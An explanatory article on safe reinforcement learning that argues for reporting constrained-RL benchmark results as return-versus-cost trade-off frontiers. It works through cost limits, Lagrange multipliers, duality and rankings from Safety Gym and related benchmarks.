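# Reporting safe reinforcement learning results as trade-off frontiers rather than single scores

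## Return, cost and the curve between them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, and after every action it receives a number, the reward, which is higher when the action helped with the task. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each available action in every situation. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, usually averaged over many episodes because both the policy and the environment involve chance.

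An agent can do harm while learning by trial and error, and a policy can also earn a high return by doing harm. Safe reinforcement learning therefore adds a second signal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the field as reward maximisation for systems that must also respect constraints, cost budgets and safety requirements. In the simplest version, the agent receives both a reward and a cost at each time step, and the cost is 1 if it did something unsafe and 0 otherwise. "Cost" below means the total over an episode, again usually an average.

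In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei gave the standard argument for keeping reward and cost separate instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward for every unsafe step. Nobody can work out before training which penalty corresponds to a given safety requirement. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour; if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Even a penalty that eventually produces a careful agent doesn't limit the harm the agent does while learning. They also expected prohibitions to transfer between tasks better than goals, since a cost function for not striking people applies whatever job the robot has.

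Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) also argue in *Position* that explicit limits make researchers more accountable than penalty weights do, which matters for how results are reported. Anyone can check whether a policy takes "at most 25 unsafe steps per episode", but "we used a penalty weight of 0.3" makes no checkable claim about the policy. Lowering the weight relaxes the requirement just as raising a limit would, yet it can pass for routine tuning. They confine the argument to non-negotiable requirements and accept that penalties may suit soft preferences better.

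Even when reward and cost are separate signals, the cost function may measure the wrong things. Ray and colleagues acknowledge critics' objection that separating them only moves the problem, because somebody still has to write the cost function. If it is badly written, an agent can behave dangerously without incurring any cost. Ray and colleagues reply that designers can learn cost functions from human data, as they do reward functions. That may be so, but in the benchmarks below the designers wrote the cost functions by hand.

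### The constrained problem

The usual formal statement is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, and a reward for each step. A CMDP adds a cost for each step and a cost limit $d$. Write $r_t$ and $c_t$ for the reward and cost at step $t$, and let

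$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]$$

be the expected return and expected cost of a policy $\pi$. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

A policy whose average cost is at or below $d$ is feasible. Nothing in the mathematics supplies $d$; a person chooses it.

Many papers discount later steps, multiplying each reward and cost by a factor that shrinks over time, and then report undiscounted totals. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark, does this. The constraint also applies to the average cost across episodes. A policy with zero cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 200 in the tenth averages 20, so it is feasible at a limit of 25. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) says the formulation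 "provides only statistical safety guarantees".

A common way to attack the problem is to turn it into a single objective, the Lagrangian:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

The number $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, and it works as a price: how much return one unit of cost is worth. With $\lambda$ held fixed, the term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so the agent simply maximises return minus $\lambda$ times cost. Most Lagrangian algorithms let the price move instead. After each round of training they apply an update such as

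$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. When all goes well, it settles where the agent just meets the limit. So $d$ specifies a result and $\lambda$ specifies a rate of exchange, and no general formula converts one into the other. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured the relation on eight tasks and found that the right multiplier for a given limit varied a great deal from task to task.

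### Two routes across a warehouse

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a warehouse by a fast route through areas where people work or a slow route around them.

| Route | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 40 |
| Slow | 4 | 5 |

Each row is an operating point, the return and cost that one policy reaches. One operating point dominates another if it is at least as good on both numbers and better on at least one. The fast route's return is 6 higher than the slow route's, but its cost is 35 higher, so neither dominates.

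Which route is better depends on the cost limit $d$, even though the robot and the warehouse stay the same. At $d = 10$, only the slow route is feasible, so it is the better choice. At $d = 50$, both are feasible, and the fast route is better because it has the higher return. At $d = 3$, neither is feasible, so the robot should stay where it is or someone should find a third route.

Using a multiplier $\lambda$ to combine return and cost into one score makes the same choice less visibly. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the fast route scores $10 - 4 = 6$ and the slow one $4 - 0.5 = 3.5$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the scores are $-10$ and $1.5$, so the slow route ranks higher. Anyone who publishes only the scores has therefore already chosen how heavily to penalize an unsafe step.

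Some routes can be compared without choosing a cost limit. Suppose a third, clumsy route has return 3 and cost 12. The slow route dominates it, and the clumsy route is never the right choice, because any limit that allows it also allows the slow route, which has a higher return. Points that no other point in the comparison dominates are Pareto-efficient, and together they form the frontier, which here consists of the fast and slow routes. When many policies are plotted with cost on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis, the frontier becomes a rising curve, because allowing more cost makes a higher return possible. Spoor and colleagues describe solving a CMDP as picking the point on the frontier that corresponds to the chosen limit.

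The slope of that curve is the extra return gained per extra unit of permitted cost, and it can vary along the curve. On a simulated task in which a small robot drives in circles, Spoor and colleagues found that the curve was steep below a cost of about 20 and fairly flat above it. Lowering the cost limit from 150 to 100 on that task would reduce the robot's return only a little, while lowering it from 20 to 10 would reduce it a lot.

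Real detours can also sacrifice much less return than the warehouse robot's. Tomilin and colleagues plotted the paths of two agents that had to reach one goal after another in an arena full of hazard zones. An agent trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that ignores cost) drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals in the episode. An agent trained with CRPO, a safe-learning algorithm, steered round most of the hazards and reached 31. Neither result dominates the other. Few people would hesitate to choose the CRPO agent, but that choice rests on their own judgement that avoiding most of the hazards is worth reaching two fewer goals.

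One objection to treating the whole curve as open for choice comes from Ray and colleagues, who argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, a level below which further reductions no longer make the system meaningfully safer, and that the cost limit marks this level. If 10 is that level for the warehouse, a route with return 3.9 and cost 2 is slightly worse than the slow route, because reducing the cost from 5 to 2 doesn't make the warehouse meaningfully safer, yet both routes are efficient on a frontier plot. For a factory with a safety standard, this is a good reason to work from the limit. A simulated arena has nobody to injure and no safety standard, so it is hard to see what would set its saturation point, and the case for showing the curve is stronger.

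### The question a benchmark should answer

If the published record for the warehouse is the fast route, a new method with return 4 and cost 5 cuts cost by almost 90 per cent. But this only matches the slow route, which was always available and which the old method might have found under a stricter limit. A new method with return 8 and cost 5 would dominate the slow route and so improve what the robot can achieve. A benchmark of safe learning should show whether a method has made better results achievable or has only moved to another point that was already achievable. A table with one row per method often can't show this, because an old method on a more cautious setting and a better method can produce very similar rows.

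Some authors test whether a baseline with a tighter limit could match their own method's gain in safety. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) proposes a driving agent that anticipates hazards using a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text. For comparison, the authors retrained a Lagrangian baseline at limits of 15 and 35 on a simulated racing task. The baseline overshot the tighter limit by more, and they concluded that their agent lay off the baseline's curve. This is the right experiment, but they ran it with a single random seed (the starting number that fixes a run's chance events), which is weak evidence for the shape of a curve.

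One method sometimes dominates another, doing better on both return and cost, but trade-offs are more common. *BCPPO* (2026) compares its algorithm with others on return and on CVaR, the average cost over the worst fraction of episodes. The new algorithm's average result was better on both measures in 13 of 30 comparisons, and better on one but worse on the other in 17. The 95 per cent intervals favoured it on both measures in only three of the 30. Tomilin and colleagues ran seven safe-learning methods on eight tasks and found that none dominated on every task.

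Authors have three main ways of reporting such results:

- They can fix one cost limit and rank the methods by return, usually putting every infeasible method below every feasible one, as Ray and colleagues did for Safety Gym, their 2019 benchmark.
- They can run each method at many settings and plot the curve, or at least report several points on it, as *OmniPiano* (2026) does for piano-playing robot hands at four cost limits from 4.32 to 144.
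- They can compress return and cost into one number by subtracting weighted cost, as in Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, where the score is 75 times the reward, plus a bonus for finishing early, minus 200 times the side effects.

### The simulated tasks

Most of the published numbers come from a small set of simulated robots. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, extended the older Safety Gym into a larger library of tasks, and Tomilin and colleagues call the result the most widely used benchmark of its kind. Its navigation tasks put a robot in a flat arena with a random layout. The simplest robot, Point, can only turn and drive forwards or backwards. The velocity tasks use simulated bodies with joints, among them a one-legged hopper, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The library's documentation, in Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, *Button*,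 *Push*, *Circle* and *Safe Velocity* pages, gives these rules for the first constrained level:

| Task | What earns reward | What adds cost |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Moving towards a goal and reaching it, after which a new goal appears | Entering any of eight hazard zones |
| Button | Approaching and touching the correct one of four buttons | Pressing a wrong button, touching a moving obstacle, entering a hazard zone |
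| Push | Approaching a box and moving it to a goal | Entering either of two hazard zones |
| Circle | Moving fast around a circle, close to its rim | Crossing a boundary on either side |
| Velocity | Moving forward, the faster the better | Each step above a speed limit |

Episodes last 1,000 steps in Goal, Button and Push and 500 in Circle. A second level adds obstacles, or stricter boundaries in Circle. For the velocity tasks, the designers trained PPO without a constraint, then set each body's speed limit at half the top speed it had reached.

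That design puts reward and cost in direct conflict, because both depend on speed, and the results resemble those from the warehouse. On the ant, Ji and colleagues measured a return of about 5,900 and a cost of 944 for plain PPO, against 3,222 and 5.4 for PPO-Lag, the same algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier. Across the velocity tasks, they report 98 per cent less cost for 45 per cent less reward. In the navigation tasks, the conflict depends on the layout, because a hazard matters only when it lies on the robot's way to a goal.

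The same numerical limit can therefore be mild on one task and severe on another. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) tested four methods on six of these tasks with a uniform limit of 20. On Goal, three of the four still earned returns above 23. On Push no method got past 2, and on Button none got past 3, so the authors could not tell the methods apart on either task.

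## Ranking methods at one cost limit

Authors who rank safe-learning methods at a single cost limit very often set it at 25. Both the number and the ranking rules come from Ray and colleagues' 2019 Safety Gym experiments.

### The Safety Gym protocol

Safety Gym has 18 tasks with a cost signal. Three robots (Point, the wheeled Car and the four-legged Doggo) each attempt Goal, Button and Push at two levels of difficulty. A cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode lets the robot act unsafely in an average of 2.5 per cent of steps. Ray and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds per task, for 10 million steps with Point and Car and 100 million with Doggo.

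They measured average return, average cost and a third quantity, the cost rate:

$$\rho_C = \frac{\text{total cost during training}}{\text{total number of steps during training}}$$

The cost rate is included because the final cost leaves out harm the agent did while learning. An agent could drive through hazards for nine million steps, drive carefully for the last million and finish with a cost of 5. An agent whose average training episode just met the limit would have a cost rate of 25/1,000, or 0.025. Ray and colleagues admitted that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same cost rate as a steady run, although the steady one is clearly preferable, and that bad behaviour early in a very long run can have little effect on the rate.

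For ranking, they highlighted two rules, while allowing that other situations may call for different ones:

- Every agent that breaks the limit is strictly worse than every agent that meets it.
- Between two feasible agents with equal amounts of training, dominance decides, with cost rate taking the place of final cost.

Returns and costs differ in scale from task to task, so they divided each measurement by the value that plain PPO had reached on the same task. With a superscript $E$ for PPO's value on task $E$, the three normalised metrics are

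$$\bar J_R = \frac{J_R}{J_R^{E}}, \qquad \bar M_C = \frac{\max(0,\; J_C - d)}{\max(\epsilon,\; J_C^{E} - d)}, \qquad \bar\rho_C = \frac{\rho_C}{\rho_C^{E}},$$

where $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ prevents division by zero. The middle one, the violation, is the excess over the limit as a fraction of PPO's excess. If PPO ends with a cost of 125 and another method with 45, that method's violation is 20/100, or 0.2. On a task where PPO's cost is 325, the same 0.2 would stand for a cost of 85. A method that stays far below the limit on one task gets no credit to set against a breach on another, because the violation never falls below zero.

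### Why a limit and not a trade-off

The first rule is severe, and it rests on the saturation argument that cutting cost below the limit brings no real gain in safety. Ray and colleagues used this argument to explain why they chose constraints over multi-objective reinforcement learning, which treats return and cost as two goals to trade off and has no standard counterpart to the limit. They also appealed to engineering practice, where safety engineers reduce harm by keeping a system out of hazardous conditions, which amounts to constraining its behaviour. They considered scores built from return alone, such as a guaranteed minimum return, inadequate because these don't separate how well an agent does its job from how safely it does it. They also rejected the idea that an agent is safe if it never does anything irreversible, since that forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones.

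Ray and colleagues' rules apply the saturation argument to final cost but not to cost rate. If saturation sets in at 25, two agents with final costs of 3 and 24 are equally safe, and the rules treat them as equal. But a lower cost rate always counts in an agent's favour, even far below 0.025. Ray and colleagues defend this by arguing that equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk, so a measure should count all cost, not only the excess over the limit. That is a good reason, but it seems to apply equally after training, when the second agent does eight times as many unsafe things as the first.

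### The verdict on CPO

The main results are averages over the 18 tasks. TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) is an earlier method related to PPO that restricts how far the policy can move in one update. CPO (constrained policy optimisation) adds the cost constraint to TRPO and recalculates the penalty from scratch at every update. Achiam, who co-created the benchmark, had introduced CPO two years before it.

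| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

On return and cost rate alone, none of the three constrained methods dominates another. CPO has the highest return and the highest cost rate, PPO-Lagrangian has the lowest of both, and TRPO-Lagrangian is in between. Ray and colleagues concluded, to their surprise, that CPO performs poorly compared with the Lagrangian methods. That conclusion depends on the violation column, and therefore on the cost limit of 25.

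Part of the verdict on CPO holds whatever cost limit one prefers, because CPO did not keep to the limit it was given. On average, its overshoot was 59 per cent as large as that of PPO, which had no limit to follow.

Whether CPO offers a worse trade-off between return and cost is a separate question. Suppose an operator chose a policy at random before each episode, using the PPO policy about 59 per cent of the time and the TRPO-Lagrangian policy otherwise. The average violation would be close to CPO's 0.593, but the average return would be about 0.72, lower than CPO's 0.784. This comparison is rough because the figures are averages over 18 different tasks. Ray and colleagues trained every constrained method with a cost limit of 25, so their results don't show whether a Lagrangian method with a looser limit would have beaten CPO.

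The first rule also hides some improvements. On the six Point tasks, CPO matched PPO's return (1.005 against 1.0) with about half the cost rate and about a third of the violation, so it dominates PPO there by a wide margin. But both methods exceed the limit, and the rules place infeasible agents below feasible ones without ranking them against each other.

CPO did especially badly on the Doggo tasks, with a return of 0.552 and a violation of 1.065, both worse than plain PPO's. PPO-Lagrangian nearly complied with the limit, with a violation of 0.021, but its return was 0.0. TRPO-Lagrangian's return was 0.054. Ray and colleagues wrote that the constrained algorithms struggled to learn safe walking and that harder tasks needed more research. Still, if a violation of 0.021 counts as noise, their first rule ranks PPO-Lagrangian, which earned no return, above CPO, which earned about half of PPO's.

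### Winners that do nothing

The same thing has happened in later benchmarks. Ji and colleagues kept the limit of 25 for Safety-Gymnasium and reported normalised cost, the measured cost divided by the limit, so anything above 1 is a violation. Their main table marks the highest return within the limit as the "optimal policy" for each task. On the Button task with the Point robot, seven of the eight safe-learning methods exceeded the limit. The eighth, CPPO-PID (a Lagrangian method with a steadier way of adjusting the multiplier), was marked optimal with a normalised cost of 0.84 and a return of 0.00. With the Car robot, the optimal policy was PPO-Lag, whose return was 1 per cent of PPO's. With a racing car, every safe-learning method exceeded the limit, so none was marked optimal.

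The higher-ranked algorithm can even have a negative return. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, the results page of a software library, covers many of the same tasks, again at a cost limit of 25. On Button with the Point robot, the algorithm PPOSaute had a return of −1.47 and a cost of 22.60, while RCPO had a return of 3.65 and a cost of 26.30. The robot earns reward by approaching the correct button, so a negative return means it moved away on balance. Only PPOSaute is within the limit, so the first rule ranks it higher.

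Standing still is sometimes the right thing for a robot to do, as it was for the delivery robot at a limit of 3. But when a method that stands still ranks first, no method has solved the task within the limit, and the ranking makes this look like a success. A robot that never moves would be a useful extra row in the table, because any method that fails to beat its return of zero has learned nothing useful. Ray and colleagues, Ji and colleagues, and OmniSafe did not include such a row in their tables.

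### A narrow miss

The first rule also makes an agent's rank jump at the limit. On Goal with the Car robot, OmniSafe's TRPOLag earned 27.04 at a cost of 26.80, and PPOLag earned 13.27 at 21.72. TRPOLag earned twice the return and went over by fewer than two unsafe steps in a thousand, yet it ranks below PPOLag. (PPOLag's cost also carries a spread of ±32, so which of them is really feasible is doubtful.)

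The choice between "at most 25" and "less than 25" as the cost limit can change which algorithm wins. OmniSafe includes two algorithms that end an episode early when the agent uses up its cost allowance, and on many of the harder tasks their cost is exactly 25.00 with no spread. Ray and colleagues wrote the constraint with a "less than or equal" sign, which makes those results feasible. Tomilin and colleagues' 2026 benchmark counts a policy as safe only when its cost is below 25. On Button with the Car robot, an early-stopping algorithm wins under the first convention with a return of 4.47, while TRPOPID wins under the second with a return of −0.31.

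In practice, authors tolerate small breaches of the limit. Ray and colleagues asked for an average violation of zero or "within noise of zero". *Safety Modulation*, a 2025 paper on a method that reduces rewards according to predicted cost, similarly reports that its own method and two others "approximately uphold" the limit on three Point tasks. Plain PPO and CPO each earned more reward on two of those tasks, but the authors dismissed both as "failing the goal of safe RL" because they went far over the limit. That seems fair for large breaches. For small ones, the judgment depends largely on how much excess is allowed, and neither phrase sets a numerical tolerance.

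The best argument for ranking methods at one cost limit is that real safety requirements are limits. If a factory's safety standard sets a cost limit of 25 and a robot averages 26.8, the factory may not run it, however much it would produce. A smooth score that let extra return make up for the breach would be wrong for this decision. But this argument only applies to limits that someone has based on the harm that exceeding them would cause.

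### Where the limit comes from

Safety Gym's designers, Ray and colleagues, deliberately left the cost limit out of the tasks because they thought whoever designs the system should choose it. They used a limit of 25 in their own experiments, which they reported in a paragraph on hyperparameters, alongside network and batch sizes, without giving a reason there.

The cost limit of 25 has remained in use. Ji and colleagues used it in 2023, as did OmniSafe, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Tomilin and colleagues applied it to a new suite in which some costs don't count steps. One cost grows as the agent goes deeper into a hazard, and another as it rises above a permitted height, so a cost of 25 can't mean the same thing there as it did for Ray and colleagues. Tomilin and colleagues say that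 users can adjust the limit. They summarize their results by counting "wins", the tasks on which a method earned the highest return while safe, and they use ten seeds where Ray and colleagues used three. *HASARD* (2025), whose tasks agents must solve from camera images, likewise picks out the highest reward among the methods that stay within the budget.

### A limit of 20 for every task

The clearest test of a uniform limit is in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*. Its authors studied agents that have to infer the safety constraint from judgements about which of two episodes was safer. They compared their own method, PbCRL, with two older ways of doing this, RLSF and PPO-BT, and with PPO-Lag, which had access to the true costs. In the main experiments they set the limit task by task: 5 for the velocity tasks, 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button.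 They then repeated the experiment with 20 everywhere. These are the returns on the two hardest tasks:

| Method | Push, limit 35 | Push, limit 20 | Button, limit 40 | Button, limit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 4.77 | 1.81 | 8.96 | 2.62 |
| PbCRL | 3.20 | 1.77 | 8.73 | 1.78 |
| RLSF | 1.07 | 0.73 | −2.01 | −2.73 |
| PPO-BT | 4.09 | 1.90 | 9.01 | 1.97 |

The paper's conclusion that the methods were indistinguishable at a cost limit of 20 is about right for return, except for RLSF on Button. On Push, the gap in return between PPO-Lag and PbCRL shrank from 1.57 to 0.04. Costs still differed a good deal. PPO-BT exceeded the limit on both tasks (28.21 on Push and 25.72 on Button), while RLSF stayed well under it (14.42 and 3.37).

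So the first rule would still produce a ranking on Push, but the ranking would be odd. RLSF would outrank PbCRL with less than half the return, because PbCRL's cost of 20.66 was just over the limit. The results at the limit of 20 are reported without a spread, and a difference of 0.66 in cost could easily be chance.

The cost limit of 5 was too strict to separate the methods on Push and Button, but it hardly constrained the agents on the velocity tasks. Raising it to 20 increased PPO-Lag's return by about 7 per cent for the simulated cheetah, 6 per cent for the humanoid and less than 1 per cent for the two-legged walker.

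The paper's remedy is to scale the limit with the difficulty of the task, which it calls standard practice. This works if the aim is to tell methods apart, but it is hard to reconcile with the saturation argument. A person near a robot is just as easily hurt when the robot's task is harder, so there is no safety reason to double the limit between Goal and Button. A limit chosen this way depends on what current methods can achieve.

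### Limits chosen to suit the methods

Other authors have adjusted the limit for the same reason. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) tried a limit of 0 on a simulated robot hand and several walking robots. The agents failed very rarely but learned nothing about the task, so the authors raised the limit to 0.1 for their method and the baselines. This was probably practical, since comparing agents that have all learned nothing isn't very useful. By contrast, *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a limit of 5 for its main results because it is strict. Its method learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes and works with any limit.

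*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark with 72 test settings, set a target cost of zero for every safe-learning method. CPO and the Lagrangian methods had trouble reaching it. The rule that puts feasible agents first can't rank methods when none is feasible, and *GUARD* didn't rely on it. The paper reported return, cost and cost rate as fractions of unconstrained TRPO's values, and described which groups of algorithms gave up return for safety and which gave up safety for return.

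Changing the limit also affects methods differently, so a single limit can favour one of them. In *OmniPiano*, CPO earned less reward and hit fewer right keys at the two strictest limits than at the two loosest, as expected. CUP, another constrained algorithm, played least accurately at the loosest limit, though this may be noise because there were only three seeds per limit. Both methods exceeded the strictest limit, 4.32, so neither would count as feasible there.

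Even in medicine, where real safety limits exist, the cost limit given to an algorithm may not be one of them. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) tests treatment policies at cost limits from 2.8 to 3.3. It also measures how often lactate, a substance in the blood that rises when tissues lack oxygen, was at a safe level after the first 20 hours. One version of CPO was almost perfectly safe by this measure at some cost limits and noticeably worse at others. The authors concluded that the limit should be chosen together with the algorithm and the timing of treatment. A doctor here needs the lactate level to be safe, and the cost limit is a setting that helps a particular algorithm achieve that. Two algorithms may need different settings to reach the same level of safety, so giving both the same cost limit may not hold them to the same standard.

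## Tracing a frontier by changing the multiplier or the limit

Training a method at one cost limit gives one operating point. To get a curve, researchers train it many times, changing either the multiplier λ or the cost limit d between runs. In theory both approaches lead to the same frontier, but in practice either can leave large gaps between points, and a plotted curve can pass through points that no single trained policy reaches.

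### Fixing the price or fixing the limit

In a multiplier sweep, a researcher holds the multiplier λ constant while training an agent to maximise return minus λ times cost. The researcher then measures the policy's return and cost, plots them as a point and repeats the process with another value of λ. Training doesn't use a cost limit, so someone who wants a policy with a cost of 25 has to find the right multiplier by trial and error.

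For a limit sweep, the researcher picks a limit d and lets λ adapt. The simplest rule for updating λ is the gradient update from the opening section, which adds a small multiple of the excess cost, $J_C - d$, to λ after each round of training. The researcher then repeats the run with another limit, as in the racing experiment with limits of 15 and 35.

The gradient update tends to overshoot. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explained why in terms of control engineering. Under this rule λ is a running sum of past excesses, so it keeps rising as long as the cost is over the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast. When the cost finally reaches the limit, λ is at its peak and pushes the cost well below. Then λ falls, again too late, and the cost swings back over. Their remedy adds two terms. With $\Delta_k =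 J_{C,k} - d$ for the excess at round $k$,

$$I_k = \max(0,\; I_{k-1} + \Delta_k),$$

$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D \max(0,\; J_{C,k} - J_{C,k-1})\big).$$

The $K_I$ term is the old running sum. The $K_P$ term (proportional) responds to the current excess, and the $K_D$ term (derivative) responds to any rise in cost since the previous round. Engineers call the combination PID control. With $K_P$ and $K_D$ at zero, it reduces to the gradient update.

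Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost falls over three rounds from 45 to 35 to 25. With $K_I = 0.01$ alone, λ is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, so it is still at its highest value when the cost reaches the limit. Adding $K_P = 0.01$ makes λ 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, so it is larger at first and has started to fall by the time the cost reaches the limit. Stooke and colleagues tried both rules on the Button task with the four-legged Doggo robot at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, and the proportional term damped the swings.

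A value of λ also means little without knowing the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the multiplier that selects it 10 times larger. Stooke and colleagues therefore proposed rescaling the cost's influence during training so that reward and cost have equal influence at λ = 1. The cost's share of the total influence is then λ/(1 + λ), which is 9 per cent at λ = 0.1 and 91 per cent at λ = 10. This makes multipliers easier to compare between tasks, but λ no longer represents a fixed amount of return per unit of cost, because the rescaling factor changes during training.

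### Mixing the two routes

The warehouse robot from the opening section has a fast route (return 10, cost 40) and a slow one (return 4, cost 5). Only the slow route meets a cost limit of 25 by itself, but the robot can also choose between the two at random before each trip. If it takes the fast route with probability $p$, its average return is $4 + 6p$ and its average cost is $5 + 35p$. Setting the average cost to 25 gives $p = 4/7$ and an average return of 7.43, nearly twice the slow route's.

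The same trick works for any two policies. Every point on the straight line between two achievable operating points is also achievable, which means the achievable set is convex. The frontier therefore can't dip below the straight line between any two of its points. As cost increases, it may stay straight or flatten out, but it can't get steeper.

The robot doesn't even need to toss its coin at the start. For any policy, let $\nu(s,a)$ be the share of time, discounted for later steps, that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Expected return and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares. A policy that picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

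$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{\nu(s,a)}{\sum_{b} \nu(s,b)}$$

produces the same shares, and so the same return and cost, without any memory of what happened earlier. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post that works through the argument, credits the result to Eitan Altman's textbook on constrained Markov decision processes.

The limit applies only to the average cost, so the mixed robot counts as feasible even though its cost is 40 on four trips out of seven.

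### The right price, and still the wrong policy

Convexity is the reason the Lagrangian gives the right answer, at least for the value of the best return. Let $P$ be the highest return of any feasible policy, and let

$$D = \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\, \max_\pi \big[J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big].$$

$D$ is never below $P$, because the best feasible policy scores at least $P$ at every λ. The difference $D - P$ is the duality gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero for discounted problems under three assumptions:

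- The reward and cost at each step are bounded.
- At least one policy keeps strictly below the limit (Slater's condition).
- The agent may use any randomised policy.

Their proof treats the best return as a function of the limit and uses the mixing argument to show that this function is concave. In the warehouse at $d = 25$, the fast route scores $10 - 15\lambda$ and the slow route scores $4 + 20\lambda$. The larger of the two scores is lowest where they are equal, at $\lambda = 6/35$ (about 0.171). Both scores are then 7.43, the same return that mixing achieved.

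Paternain and colleagues concluded that penalty weights and limits "trace the same Pareto front". This is correct as a statement about values, but a multiplier sweep won't necessarily find every policy on the front. The fast route scores higher when λ is below 6/35, and the slow route scores higher when λ is above it. At exactly 6/35, the two routes and every mixture of them tie, so nothing leads a learning algorithm to settle on the mixture with $p = 4/7$. A sweep over 25 multipliers would almost certainly produce only two distinct points, and a reader could easily take the gap between them to mean that no policy has a cost of 25.

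The same four researchers made this point two years later in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes an agent that moves among three places and must spend at least a third of its time in each of two of them, and otherwise as much time as possible in the third. Choosing at random between the available moves solves the problem. But with a weight on each requirement, the agent either ignores both requirements or spends all its time at one place, unless both weights equal 1. In that case every policy scores the same, including those that violate the requirements.

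An adaptive multiplier gets around the tie by switching between the two routes. In the warehouse, each round on the fast route is 15 over the limit and raises λ, while each round on the slow route is 20 under and lowers it. The changes balance when the robot uses the fast route in four rounds out of seven, so over a long run the average cost is 25 and the average return is 7.43. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that, in general, the long-run average meets the constraints and its return falls short of the best possible by an amount that shrinks with the step size. But they also stressed that stopping at a given round doesn't guarantee a near-optimal policy. If training stops during a fast round, the saved policy has a cost of 40.

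A benchmark that averages return and cost over the last stretch of training would report the warehouse robot at a return of 7.43 and a cost of 25, although neither policy it learned produces that combination. A neural network learns in small steps, so it won't switch between extremes as cleanly as this. In a simulation of the three-place task with small learning steps, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found that the policy switched about 8,000 rounds after the multiplier had crossed the tipping point, and this delay made the temporary violations larger.

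### Deterministic policies and imperfect training

Many operators would rather not have a robot that makes random choices. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* mentions accountability and explainability as reasons, with websites and self-driving cars as examples. Without randomisation, the duality gap can be large. In the warehouse at a limit of 25, the best deterministic choice is the slow route with a return of 4, while $D$ is still 7.43, so the gap is 3.43. The blog post gives an example in which restricting the agent to deterministic policies loses as much as the full difference between the best policy and the worst. It also proves that checking whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for every large problem.

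Deterministic policies also create points that no multiplier sweep can find. Suppose the warehouse has a side route with return 6 and cost 25. Neither of the other routes dominates it, and for a robot that can't randomise it is the best choice at a limit of 25. But it beats the fast route only when λ is above 0.267 and the slow route only when λ is below 0.1, so no multiplier selects it. A limit sweep could find it by searching directly among feasible policies, but not by adjusting λ.

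Randomness in the environment can sometimes replace the coin. If the robot starts each trip from a random place, it can take the fast route from some starting places and the slow route from others, without choosing between them at random. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) cites work by Feinberg and Piunovskiy on problems of this type, where no single starting state or next state has a positive probability. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, studied when mixtures of finitely many deterministic policies are enough. The navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium have random layouts, so the gaps there may be smaller than in the warehouse example.

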